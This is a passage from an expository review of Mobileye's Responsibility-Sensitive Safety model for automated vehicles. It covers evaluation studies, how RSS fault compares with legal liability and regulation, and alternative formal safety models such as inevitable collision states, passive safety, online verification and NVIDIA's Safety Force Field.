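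To compare safety, they used the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A low value means that a crash is near. In most of the near-crashes, the lowest value averaged 1.65 s with the human driver and 4.08 s with one of the modified controllers. With the other controller, it rose from 1.53 s to 3.44 s. RSS made at least 80 per cent of the near-crashes less severe. (An earlier version of the study, by Hassanin, Wang and Wu (2021), in *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios*, put this at 88 per cent.)

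These are large improvements, but none is a prevented collision, because the human drivers had avoided a crash in all 223 cases. Up to 45 near-crashes may have been no less severe with RSS, and a regulator would most want to examine those. The improvement may also not be due to RSS. The simulated car's controller monitored the road continuously, and any controller that does so would probably do better than a distracted driver. Measuring what RSS contributes would require running the same controller with and without it.

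Time to collision is also an odd measure for RSS because the model's inventors, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, consider it a poor one. Their *Vision Zero* (2018) gives the example of a car at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s. The gap closes so slowly that the time to collision is still 2 s when the cars are only 2 cm apart. The measure ignores what would happen if the front car braked, which is the danger that RSS distances are meant to cover. It is more informative in a near-crash, when the gap is already closing fast.

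Pedestrians are a harder test because the right gap depends on someone who can change direction in a single step. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian Safety in an Automated Driving Environment*, found nearly 400 conflicts between cars and pedestrians in 8,000 of the Shanghai trips. They sorted these into 16 basic scenarios, then simulated the conflicts where the pedestrian was crossing the road, because those were the most frequent and most serious.

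They also calibrated the parameters with a genetic algorithm that aimed to maximize safety and minimize excess caution. An algorithm of this kind finds a range of compromises, each of which can improve on one aim only by doing worse on the other. A person still has to choose among them, so calibration does not remove the trade-off between soundness and usefulness.

With the calibrated values, RSS was safer than both the human drivers and automatic emergency braking, and it drove more smoothly. Including emergency braking makes the study more informative than a comparison with human drivers alone, because RSS and emergency braking are both automatic. The study's main weakness is that the recorded pedestrians do not react to the RSS car. On the road, a pedestrian might see the car slow down and step out sooner, or stop because the car was behaving strangely.

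### Which crashes should a car be able to prevent?

Regulators can also use a safety model to judge cars that were designed without it. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers automated driving on motorways. For three kinds of event, it uses two driver models to separate preventable crashes, which an automated car must avoid, from unpreventable ones, where it can only reduce the harm. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), Mattas, Albano and colleagues compared RSS with the driver models considered for the regulation.

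A comparison of this sort shows which crashes each model classes as preventable. It doesn't count the crashes that a car following the model would prevent. The classification can depend on the assumed reaction time, as it does for the cut-in from the previous section, in which a car going 10 m/s slower entered the ego vehicle's lane 10 m ahead. A model that reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 8 m/s² avoids the crash, so the crash counts as preventable. If the model takes 0.75 s to react, only 2.5 m remains when it starts braking, and it would have to brake at 20 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. The crash then counts as unpreventable, so a car that failed to avoid it would still pass.

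Unlike such a driver model, RSS also assigns responsibility for crashes. Two models can therefore classify the same crashes as preventable but assign responsibility for them differently.

### Mobileye's own figures

Mobileye has published two pieces of evidence for RSS, and neither contains a count of crashes that the model prevented.

Mobileye applies the rules to 37 types of crash, taken from an analysis of American crashes in 2004. For those that involve more than one road user, the company works out whom RSS would hold responsible and argues that a person would agree. For example, it groups together four kinds of rear-end crash, in which the car in front was accelerating, driving slowly, braking or stopping, and finds the rear driver responsible in all of them.

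The exercise shows that the definitions give an answer for a wide range of crashes, which is useful to know because the model is claimed to be complete. But Mobileye supplies both the RSS result and the human judgement. A better test would show the same crashes to people who did not know the RSS result. The figure of 99.4 per cent is the share of crashes that fall into the 37 types, so it measures how complete the regulator's list is, not how many crashes RSS would prevent.

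The other is the *Vision Zero* paper, named after a Swedish policy of eliminating road deaths and serious injuries. In it, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose putting RSS into cars with human drivers. Existing emergency braking systems brake very hard when a crash is only a second or two away. Their system, automatic preventive braking, would begin braking gently as soon as the gap became unsafe and continue until the gap was safe again, the car had stopped or the driver had switched the system off.

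To make the braking gentle, they limit its jerk, $j$, which is the rate at which the braking can increase. A car that has been holding a steady speed $v_0$ reaches its full braking rate after $T = a_{\min,\text{brake}}/j$. If it is still moving at that point, its total stopping distance is

$$v_0T - \tfrac{1}{6}jT^3 + \frac{\left(v_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}jT^2\right)^2}{2a_{\min,\text{brake}}} .$$

The paper gives no value for the jerk limit. With an illustrative limit of 4 m/s³ and the example braking rates, two cars at 20 m/s need 35 m between them, about the same as under ordinary RSS. With a limit of 2 m/s³, the braking is smoother and they need 44 m. A system that intervened so early might annoy drivers who are used to following at 30 m, although the researchers expect that most people wouldn't mind.

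They estimate that the system would eliminate roughly 99 per cent of front-to-rear crashes, and that a fuller version with cameras all around the car could eliminate the same share of all crashes. They get this figure by assuming that the system would fail in one dangerous situation in a hundred and prevent the other 99 crashes. For the fuller version, they also assume that every car has the system.

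Even if that failure rate is right, the conclusion holds only if the system's failures are unrelated to the driver's. A crash happens only when both fail, and heavy rain or a low sun can cause both to fail at once. Suppose the system failed in 1 per cent of dangerous situations overall, but in 10 per cent of those the driver also mishandled. It would then prevent 90 per cent of the crashes, leaving ten times as many as the paper predicts.

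The paper does cite one measured result, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Cars with collision warnings and emergency braking had 64 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. That is the kind of evidence RSS lacks, but it concerns the older technology that the researchers want to replace. (Later in the paper they drop the words "with injuries" and apply the 64 per cent to all front-to-rear crashes.)

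### Cars on the road

The RSS-equipped cars with the clearest commercial record use SuperVision, which a driver has to supervise, so their crash rate would reflect the driver's attention as well as the rules. Popa (2026), in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*, reports that more than 230 million cars contain Mobileye technology, but that number includes cars with any of the company's cameras, chips or software, not just those that drive by RSS.

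Mobileye's own driverless service was still a plan in June 2026, so it had no crash record against which to test the company's forecasts. CNA (2026) reported that month that Mobileye intended to put about 100 robotaxis into a large American city starting in 2027 and to have roughly 17,000 within five years. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, had said in 2025 that it would deploy driverless cars with Mobileye's technology in Dallas as soon as 2026.

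The first 100 cars will drive too few miles for us to learn much about their rate of fatal accidents. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 5 million miles. At the human rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use, one fatal accident in 30 million miles, it would have one every six years. A fleet of 17,000 cars would have about 28 a year at that rate, so if the cars were much safer than human drivers, the difference would soon be clear. But if they were a thousand times safer, they would have one fatal accident in about 35 years, and confirming that figure would take decades.

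Minor crashes are far more common and would give an earlier indication. But for outsiders to test RSS, Mobileye would have to publish the speeds and gaps before each impact and the parameter values the cars were using, as well as the number of crashes. The parameter values are needed because the same braking can comply with one set of values and violate another.

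## Does compliance match responsibility in law?

Under RSS, a car is responsible for a crash if it departed from its proper response. In court, the responsible party is whoever must pay compensation or face a penalty. The inventors of RSS have made two different claims about how these meanings of "responsible" relate.

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that RSS formalizes blame according to "the common sense of human judgement" rather than the law. For example, RSS requires a car with a green light to brake for one that has run a red light, because most people would expect it to. Under RSS, the automated car should be cleared only when people would clearly agree, but it may be blamed too readily in doubtful cases.

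The 2018 version claims instead that RSS formalizes an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, the branch of law under which injured people claim compensation. A survey could show that RSS departs from common sense, but testing it as an account of the duty of care requires comparing it with court decisions. The word "interpretation" allows some latitude, since the law requires reasonable care without specifying a distance in metres.

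Hasuo argues that the five informal principles can be used to identify who is liable for an accident. In his view, whoever did not respect them is liable, and a vehicle that respected them is not responsible. He thinks this would remove a major obstacle to automated driving, because manufacturers can't currently tell how far their liability extends.

### What a court asks

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the other party owed a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, and thereby caused the injury. Drivers owe this duty to other road users, so most disputes are about breach and causation.

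Product liability is a maker's legal responsibility for a defective product. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, distinguishes negligence, which depends on how the manufacturer performed, from strict liability, which depends on how the product performed. A manufacturer can therefore take reasonable care and still sell an unsafe car.

RSS is most useful for deciding breach, where it replaces "too close" with a formula. Its treatment of causation is cruder. Suppose a car cuts in so close that no permitted manoeuvre could prevent a crash, and the ego vehicle drifts slightly towards it after the response time. The drift breaks the ego vehicle's sideways duty, so the ego vehicle is partly responsible under RSS, even if the drift had no effect on the crash. A court would normally ask whether the crash would have happened without the drift, and if it would have, the drift would not make anyone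 liable.

### Shared fault

Both drivers can be responsible under RSS, but RSS doesn't specify each driver's share of the blame, whereas many courts do. Suppose an automated car turns across the path of an oncoming driver, who has time to stop but is looking at his phone. If a passenger is hurt, a court might assign 70 per cent of the fault to the oncoming driver and 30 per cent to the automated car for turning. Under RSS, the oncoming driver bears all the blame because he had room to stop.

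Shashua wrote in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (November 2017) that a critic of RSS would need to find an accident in which RSS's assignment of blame disagreed with common sense, and that Mobileye had not found one. The left turn comes close to being such an accident, based on Mobileye's own account of how people would share the blame.

### Foreseeable mistakes

According to the 2018 version, a car should allow for reasonable mistakes by others. Courts expect the same of human drivers. But RSS fixes in advance which mistakes a car must allow for, whereas a court considers the circumstances of each crash.

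The Changing Lanes newsletter article *Better Than Whom?* discusses a crash involving a Waymo robotaxi during a chaotic school drop-off in Santa Monica. Waymo compares its cars with a hypothetical driver who is always attentive and never tired. Koopman prefers a "careful and competent" driver who also adjusts to the setting. The article argues that, by his standard, the car should be judged on whether it was driving cautiously enough for that street, not on how quickly it reacted.

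If the parameters assume that hidden children barely move, a car can comply with the RSS rule on limited visibility and still pass a school faster than a jury would accept. Common-law courts also judge children by what can be expected at their age. When a six-year-old who runs into the road is at fault under RSS, a court might well find the child blameless and ask why the driver had not slowed down.

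Courts can also consider how bad the harm would be. In a well-known American formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. By this reasoning, braking slightly too hard for the driver behind could be the reasonable thing to do if it saves a pedestrian. RSS forbids it if it would cause a second collision.

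Shashua defends this restriction on the grounds that judgements of severity are subjective, and that the seemingly minor crash might involve a car with a baby in the back seat. He adds that if society wanted cars to cause one collision to avoid another, RSS could include "blame transitivity", under which whoever started the chain of events would be responsible for all of it. That would settle who is to blame for the second crash, but the car would still need a way to choose between the two.

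### When the car is defective

Following RSS does not protect a manufacturer from a claim that the design of RSS, or of the car, is defective. In many American states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Read literally, for instance, the 2018 rules do not require the car to brake when braking would make a crash less severe but not prevent it. An injured passenger's lawyer could argue that software that brakes in such cases is a reasonable alternative.

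The other driver's mistake would not necessarily defeat this claim. American courts have long held carmakers liable for injuries that a badly designed car made worse, even when someone else caused the collision. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and keeps the manufacturer fully liable to the victim when a defect and a third party's conduct together cause the damage. These rules are hard to reconcile with Hasuo's statement that a vehicle isn't responsible as long as it respects the principles, unless "isn't responsible" means only that the vehicle drove well.

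A claim can also concern parts of the car that RSS does not cover, such as cameras that miss a cyclist.

### Treating the computer as a driver

Product-liability cases tend to be expensive, since both sides may need experts to argue about software. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, summarizes an alternative he developed with the law professor William Widen. The law would recognise a "Computer Driver" and hold it to the same standard of negligence as a human driver, and the manufacturer would pay when it fell short. Product liability would keep its more usual role.

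In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen hold automated vehicles to the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. Koopman stresses that this means a reasonable driver, not an average one. A court could then decide most cases without examining any code, by asking how the car behaved and whether a reasonable driver would have done better.

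Widen and Koopman want legislatures to create the new category. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they point out that when a computer replaces the driver, it becomes unclear where regulation of drivers ends and regulation of equipment begins. In the United States, the federal government regulates equipment and the states regulate drivers, so without a statute, decisions about liability could shift from the states to the federal government.

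Koopman and Widen's approach resembles RSS in judging a car by how it drives. But RSS defines good driving beforehand, in formulas that an engineer can check, while Koopman and Widen leave a judge or jury to decide afterwards what it is. RSS could still serve as evidence in such a trial. Intel (2019) describes it as a "social contract" in digital form, explicit enough for investigators to check after a crash whether each party complied. A record showing that the car kept 34 m behind the car in front and braked at 4 m/s² would help a jury, but the jury could still decide that 34 m was too short.

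Koopman and Widen also have rules for cars in which a human supervises the computer, as in Mobileye's SuperVision. They worry that the human could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system over which she had little control. Koopman's two key questions are whether the car monitored the driver's attention effectively and whether she could reasonably have known that she had to intervene. Neither question can be answered with RSS, because it treats the car and its driver as a single road user.

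### Should fault matter at all?

Some legal scholars would make compliance with a standard of care largely irrelevant to compensation. In *The End of Accidents*, Wansley (2021) argues that automated vehicles rarely cause crashes but often fail to avoid preventable ones that others cause. He proposes "contact responsibility", which would make a company liable for every crash in which its vehicle touches another vehicle, a person or property, regardless of who was at fault.

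His argument is about incentives. Suppose a software improvement would cost a company $1 million a year and prevent ten crashes, each costing $200,000 and started by a careless human. The improvement would save society $2 million. If courts assigned the company 20 per cent of the fault for such crashes, the company would save only $400,000, so it would not pay for the improvement. Under contact responsibility, the company would save the full $2 million.

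If the automated car complied with RSS, it would get no blame in those crashes. That gives its maker even less reason to improve it, although the fifth rule does oblige the car to avoid crashes when it can. But contact responsibility would make the company pay when somebody drives into its stationary car. Unless the company could recover the money, careless drivers would have less reason to take care, and Templeton already expects them to take advantage of cars that always yield.

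Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law Professor Robert Rabin* describes the work of Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, who would also move away from fault. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* sets out their proposal for "Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility", which would replace both driver negligence and product defects as the basis for compensation. They compare the agreement this would require to the one that labour and management struck a century ago, which let injured workers receive compensation without proving that their employer was at fault.

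Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, is less inclined to replace existing liability rules. He uses an economic model in which several parties can each take precautions, and finds that several familiar negligence-based rules can work for a mix of human and algorithmic drivers. RSS fits more naturally into this kind of system than into Wansley's, because a negligence rule requires someone to specify the precautions.

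### Who writes the test?

A company that sells self-driving cars has an interest in how society defines the cars' mistakes. EE Times reported that the first RSS paper raised questions such as whether an industry should define safety for its own product, and whether safety is the same as assigning fault. The academics EE Times consulted were more welcoming. Koopman praised the paper as a rigorous start, though he expected some of its assumptions to fail in the real world. Missy Cummings, then at Duke University, warned that provable safety in computer science is not what test engineers mean by safety.

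Liability was one of the reasons for RSS. In Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018), Shashua argues that accidents involving self-driving cars are inevitable and that suppliers and carmakers will be liable, so a model has to establish quickly whether the car was at fault. But he called it a misunderstanding that RSS is meant to make manufacturers immune to liability, and pointed out that RSS forbids a car from causing a collision even when the car has the right of way.

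Intel wrote at the launch that the industry and regulators would agree on the definitions of fault. Weast (2019), speaking for both Intel and Mobileye, called for a common standard that industry and government would define together. He objected to safety reports in which each company argues from its own definition of safety, because nobody decides whether that definition is right.

Publishing the rules makes them easier to criticise than a standard hidden in a company's software. Having an independent body set the parameters would also help, since a company that chooses its own braking rates decides how much care it owes. But a regulator who changed only the numbers would still accept Mobileye's decisions to leave out considerations such as the severity of a crash and the division of fault.

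### What regulators require

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, prohibits the system from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The system must also avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another, a requirement that is almost the same as the fifth RSS rule. The driver models that define what is preventable represent a careful and competent driver, so a car fails if it does worse than that driver would have, whether or not it followed a set of rules.

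The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Act also requires a vehicle to be able to drive safely and legally, though it tolerates a low risk of traffic offences. RSS lets a car cross a solid line to escape a collision, so a car that complies with RSS could still commit an offence.

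In a 2024 paper, Koopman and Widen treat avoiding negligent driving as a separate requirement from having fewer accidents than humans overall. A fleet could halve road deaths and still include a car that ran a red light and killed somebody, and the victim's family could reasonably expect compensation.

In Britain, an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer to pay compensation when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, without anyone having to prove negligence. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, and a record of compliance with RSS might matter at that stage.

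Regulation 157 is in force, but much of the 2024 Act still depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The UN has been preparing a broader regulation for automated driving systems that would require manufacturers to present a structured safety argument and keep monitoring their cars on the road. Its vehicle-regulation forum planned to vote on this regulation in June 2026. Under the UN's procedure, a regulation adopted then could not take effect until about January 2027.

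### Replaying a crash with another driver

Researchers have begun to automate the comparison with a competent driver. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, train a simulated car to provoke crashes with an automated one. They then replay each crash with the provoking car on the same path and a reference driver in control of the automated car's speed. They attribute the crash to the automated car if

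$$\text{the automated car collides} \;\wedge\; \text{the reference driver does not.}$$

The researchers use three reference drivers, which differ mainly in how hard they brake and how soon they react. The main one, the Fuzzy Safety Model, comes from Regulation 157 and brakes harder as the danger grows. The second is a Japanese model of a careful driver, and the third brakes according to RSS. The table shows the share of crashes that each reference driver avoided, which the researchers would therefore attribute to the automated car.

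| Traffic recordings behind the simulation | Fuzzy Safety Model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| Chinese highways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| German roundabouts | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

On city streets, all three reference drivers avoided 73.8 per cent of the crashes and none avoided 2.2 per cent. In the remaining 24 per cent, the automated car's responsibility depends on which reference driver one chooses. Xiao and colleagues recommend reporting these disagreements, because they mark the cases where responsibility is uncertain.

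RSS attributes the most crashes to the automated car in every row, but it is not always the strictest reference. When a simpler program generated crashes by steering another car into the automated car's path, RSS avoided 15.0 per cent of them and the Japanese model avoided 36.4 per cent. That program often produced physically unrealistic motion, so a high crash count in simulation may be weak evidence about the car under test.

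The RSS column also doesn't show whether the automated car complied with RSS, and a compliance check can give the opposite result to the replay. After a sudden cut-in, a car that brakes no harder than the 2017 clause requires can comply and still crash. The replay attributes that crash to the automated car if a reference driver who braked harder would have avoided it. In the earlier case of the harmless sideways drift, the automated car is at fault under RSS, but the replay doesn't attribute the crash to it if the reference driver crashes too.

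Replay is therefore closer to how a court thinks about causation, though a court would usually imagine the same driver without the mistake rather than a different driver. The reference drivers can brake but not swerve, which makes the results less reliable at roundabouts, and the study includes no pedestrians or cyclists.

Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, start from how people actually drive. They define responsibility as how far a driver departs from what she wanted to do in order to keep everyone safe. Leaving out some minor terms, their model for two drivers chooses the actions $u_1$ and $u_2$ that minimise

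$$\gamma_1 \lVert u_1 - u_1^{\text{des}} \rVert^2 + \gamma_2 \lVert u_2 - u_2^{\text{des}} \rVert^2,$$

subject to a safety constraint, where $u^{\text{des}}$ is the action each driver wanted. A larger γ makes it more costly for that driver to adjust, so she takes less of the responsibility. For example, if two drivers must slow down by a combined 3 m/s² to avoid each other, and $\gamma_2$ is twice $\gamma_1$, the first driver slows by 2 m/s² and the second by 1 m/s².

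Nobody has labelled recordings of traffic with the correct values of γ, so Remy and colleagues train a neural network to find values that reproduce what the recorded drivers did. The network gives a range of possible allocations for each scene, because two drivers at the same junction may divide responsibility differently on different days.

These graded shares can show that one driver did most to avoid a crash, which a compliance test can't. But they describe what drivers do rather than what they ought to do. When a driver cuts in and the driver behind brakes hard to avoid him, the first driver has failed in his duty under RSS. The learned model instead assigns most of the responsibility for avoiding the crash to the driver who braked, and if drivers usually give way to people who cut in, the network will learn to assign them the larger share.

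## How do other formal models deal with unavoidable collisions?

Roboticists faced this problem before Mobileye did, because a robot in a corridor cannot stop people from walking into it. Their models, and several later ones for cars, also replace "never collide" with a requirement that a machine can meet. The models differ in what that requirement is and in how much they assume about everyone else.

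### States with no way out

Fraichard and Asama introduced the inevitable collision state to robotics. Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe it as a state in which a vehicle eventually collides, no matter what trajectory it follows. With $x$ for the vehicle's state and $u$ for a sequence of control inputs,

$$x \text{ is an inevitable collision state} \iff \forall u \;\; \exists t: \text{ the vehicle collides at time } t .$$

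Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s between two walls, towards a parked lorry, and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 25 m to stop, so at 24 m from the lorry it is already in an inevitable collision state, although the impact is still two seconds away if it brakes.

The vehicle must stay out of states in which a collision is unavoidable. Outside them, it has at least one trajectory that never leads to a collision, which it can follow as a fallback. But this works only if the vehicle knows, or assumes, how everything around it will move. *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014) points out that nobody can guarantee a viable path exists without assumptions about the obstacles.

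According to Pek and Althoff, finding inevitable collision states takes so much computation that most methods can handle only one predicted trajectory per road user while the car is driving. If a driver departs from the predicted trajectory, the method's safety guarantee no longer applies.

The definition also doesn't specify what a vehicle should do once it is in an inevitable collision state. However, *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) cites work that uses these states to trigger automatic braking in crashes between motorcycles and cars.

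### At rest when the collision comes

Passive safety accepts that collisions will happen but requires the robot to be stationary when they do. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi built a navigation method on this idea in 2012, for robots that can see only part of their surroundings. If $v$ is the robot's speed and $p_r$ and $p_o$ are the positions of the robot and an obstacle, the requirement is

$$v \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert p_r - p_o \rVert > 0 .$$

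The fallback is to brake to a standstill. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, which extends a 2013 paper by Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer, proves that a robot can always do this in time. The proof assumes only that obstacles have a known top speed, $V$. They may move in any direction and need never brake. The robot may accelerate only if its distance from every obstacle is more than

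$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + V\frac{v}{b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon\,(v+V)\right),$$

where $b$ is its braking rate, $A$ its maximum acceleration and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between its decisions. This adds the robot's own stopping distance to the distance an obstacle could cover in the meantime at top speed. If there is too little room, the robot brakes along its previous path, which it has already found to be safe.

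For example, a robot that moves at 1 m/s, accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 s needs about 3.1 m of clear space among people who walk at up to 2 m/s. With the acceleration and response time used earlier for RSS, a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² would need 168 m among other cars that drive at up to 20 m/s. It would need that distance in every direction, because the model does not rule out that a car behind or alongside will drive straight at it, so passive safety in this form suits warehouses better than motorways.

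As with RSS, there are no collisions if everybody follows passive safety. If only the robot does, passive safety still lets it "go kamikaze", as Mitsch and colleagues put it, by stopping in the path of somebody who cannot avoid hitting it.

Passive friendly safety, which they take from earlier work by Maček and colleagues, forbids this. The robot must also leave an obstacle enough room to stop, which adds

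$$\frac{V^2}{2b_o} + \tau V$$

to the distance above. Here $b_o$ is the weakest braking and τ the longest reaction time that the robot may expect of the obstacle. For a person who walks at 2 m/s, reacts in half a second and slows at 2 m/s², this adds 2 m, so the robot needs 5.1 m.

Proving the friendly version requires showing that every choice the robot's controller permits is safe, but only that the obstacle has at least one way to stop without a collision. A person who could have stopped and did not is to blame. The model leaves out the harm to her and to people who take longer than τ to react.

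Mitsch and colleagues add a version called passive orientation safety for robots that cannot see behind them. The robot is responsible only for obstacles in its field of view, and it must be able to stop before it leaves the area it can see. Anything that hits the robot from outside that area is at fault. This brings the model closer to traffic law, in which the driver behind must normally keep a safe distance. It is less suitable for two robots that travel side by side and sense only what is ahead, because they can collide when their paths cross.

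### A verified manoeuvre in reserve

Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff, at the Technical University of Munich, base their guarantee on traffic law. In his dissertation, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), Pek calls a motion plan safe if it is provably free of collisions no matter what other road users do within the law. He calls this standard legal safety.

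Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe how a car can meet it. In each planning cycle, the software

1. calculates every place that each road user could legally occupy at each moment over the next few seconds;
2. plans a fail-safe trajectory, which branches off the intended route and leads to a safe state;
3. checks that the car, allowing for errors in steering and braking, never overlaps with any of those places.

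If the check succeeds, the car continues on its intended route to the point where the new fail-safe trajectory branches off. If no new fail-safe trajectory passes, the car takes the one from the previous cycle, which already allows for everything other road users can legally do. As with the simplex architecture, nobody has to verify the planner that chooses the intended route. The car keeps the last fail-safe trajectory in a separate memory so that it can still follow that trajectory if the main computer fails.

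A trajectory that lasts four seconds could lead to a crash in the fifth. The fail-safe trajectory must therefore end in a set of states from which the car can remain safe forever, which Pek and Althoff call an invariably safe set. Their basic example is standing still behind a stopped vehicle. They work backwards from there to find the earlier states from which the car can reach this one without a collision. Finding these sets exactly takes a lot of computation, so they use a smaller set of states in which the car has room either to brake behind the vehicle ahead or to swerve into a free lane. This set is easier to find, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of road users.

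Motorway traffic needs a different final state, since a car that stops in a fast lane can cause a crash. *SanDRA* (2025), which applies set-based verification to a large language model's driving decisions, gives the example of handing over to a cruise controller that has been proved correct. The car can then end its fail-safe manoeuvre by following traffic. *SanDRA* checks for collisions against everything the vehicle ahead might do, but checks the legal following distance only against that vehicle's most likely motion, so its guarantee against collisions is stronger than its guarantee of a legal distance.

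#### What counts as legal?

Pek and colleagues assume, for instance, that other drivers stop accelerating at a set speed and do not reverse in a lane or move into lanes meant for oncoming traffic. When a road user breaks one of these rules, the software drops that assumption for them and predicts a wider range of movement. If the engineers forget a traffic rule, the car becomes more cautious, because its predictions include behaviour that the law forbids. This is an advantage over Hasuo's list of RSS rules, where a gap leaves the car without a guarantee.

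Pek concludes that any collision must involve somebody else breaking a traffic rule, but this is too strong because some of the assumptions are about physics. The simulations by Pek and colleagues limit pedestrians to an acceleration of 0.6 m/s². At that limit, a person walking at 1.4 m/s would take more than two seconds to stop, whereas most people can stop within a step or two. The proof does not cover a pedestrian who stops or turns faster than the limit allows, even though she has broken no law.

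Wider limits would make the car more cautious. If another car at 20 m/s can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s², the stretch of road where it might be is 8 m long after one second and 32 m long after two (ignoring any cap on its speed). Predicting further ahead therefore makes more of the intended routes fail the check, and the self-driving car has to plan again. The method works best with short fail-safe manoeuvres, which means hard braking. From 20 m/s, a car takes 2.5 s to stop at 8 m/s² and 5 s at 4 m/s². *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise between stopping quickly and stopping comfortably.

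The guarantee also depends on how other people behave, unlike the RSS proper response, which the ego vehicle can follow however badly others drive. In set-based planning, an illegal cut-in can invalidate the stored trajectory and every new one. The car still has a trajectory to follow, but it may hit the intruder. Legal safety does not cover that collision because the intruder broke the law, and it does not rank one crash as worse than another.

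#### How it performed

Pek and colleagues timed the method on an ordinary 1.4 GHz processor. The calculation took 16 ms for a motorway scene with three other vehicles, including 11 ms to predict where those vehicles might be. It took 14 ms for a city scene in which a pedestrian crossed against a red light. At these speeds, a car could repeat the calculation many times a second, though both scenes had few road users.

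Pek also reports more than a hundred tests with a BMW 7 Series, in which the verification layer kept the car safe even when the planner above it ignored all other road users. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, repeated this with critical situations recorded in city traffic. A planner that ignores other road users is a severe test of the verification layer. But the vehicles and pedestrians in the BMW tests were simulated, and people in a recording do not react to what the car does.

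A safety layer could achieve such results by stopping all the time. Pek tested for this using recordings of dense city traffic and found that the car did not become overly conservative. This finding does not show whether his method lets a car drive more freely than RSS would.

### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

The American chipmaker NVIDIA sells software for self-driving cars that includes its own safety model, the Safety Force Field. In this model, each road user has a safety procedure, such as driving straight and braking. According to *Safety Potential (SP)*, an entry in Criticality Metrics, an online catalogue of risk measures, every such procedure must bring the road user to a full stop in a finite time.

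A road user's claimed set is the region of space and time it would take up while carrying out this procedure. NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* explains that the set lies between two braking schedules, the gentlest that the procedure allows and the hardest that is physically feasible. When two claimed sets overlap, both road users must act. NVIDIA describes software that tests small changes in steering and braking to see which would most reduce the "safety potential", a number for how unsafe the situation is.

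For one car following another, this gives much the same result as the RSS safe distance. The sets overlap when the rear car, braking gently, could reach a place where the front car might be if it braked as hard as possible. With the response time, acceleration and braking rates from the RSS example, that happens at a gap of 34 m.

In *Innovation Requires Originality*, Mobileye accuses NVIDIA of replicating all five RSS rules in its Safety Force Field and renaming the proper response a "safety procedure". Mobileye is a competitor with an interest in the answer, but the two models do share a basic structure. They differ most clearly in how they choose a response. RSS uses the history of the two gaps to determine which car must do what, whereas the Safety Force Field chooses the control that most reduces the overlap.

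The software predicts collisions on the assumption that all actors carry out their safety procedures. If one keeps accelerating, the prediction is wrong and a collision may follow. Since every procedure ends at a standstill, the model also has to treat stopping as safe, even in places where it isn't.

### Rules that keep traffic moving

A car that never sets off complies with RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want their rules to be useful as well as sound, but they do not prove that a compliant car will reach its destination. Goal-aware RSS includes such a proof only for particular manoeuvres. Mitsch and colleagues prove that the safety rules for their ground robots leave enough freedom to reach a series of waypoints and get through a junction.

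*Rules of the Road*, by Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, goes further and proves that every car in a network reaches its destination. The cars move on a grid and all follow the same protocol. Each car's backup plan is to brake as hard as possible until it stops, and no car may do anything that would make its own or another car's backup plan unsafe. Safety follows by induction, as in RSS.

Progress requires a way to settle disputes. Suppose two cars want to change lanes into the same space. Each has a count of the turns it has waited since it last moved forward. The car with the higher count goes first, and its count returns to zero once it moves forward, so no car can lose forever.

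Cars can still block each other in a ring, each waiting for the one in front. Cai and colleagues rule this out by assuming sparse traffic. If $M$ is the number of grid points in the smallest loop of road, leaving out junctions, the number of cars $N$ must satisfy

$$N < M - 1 .$$

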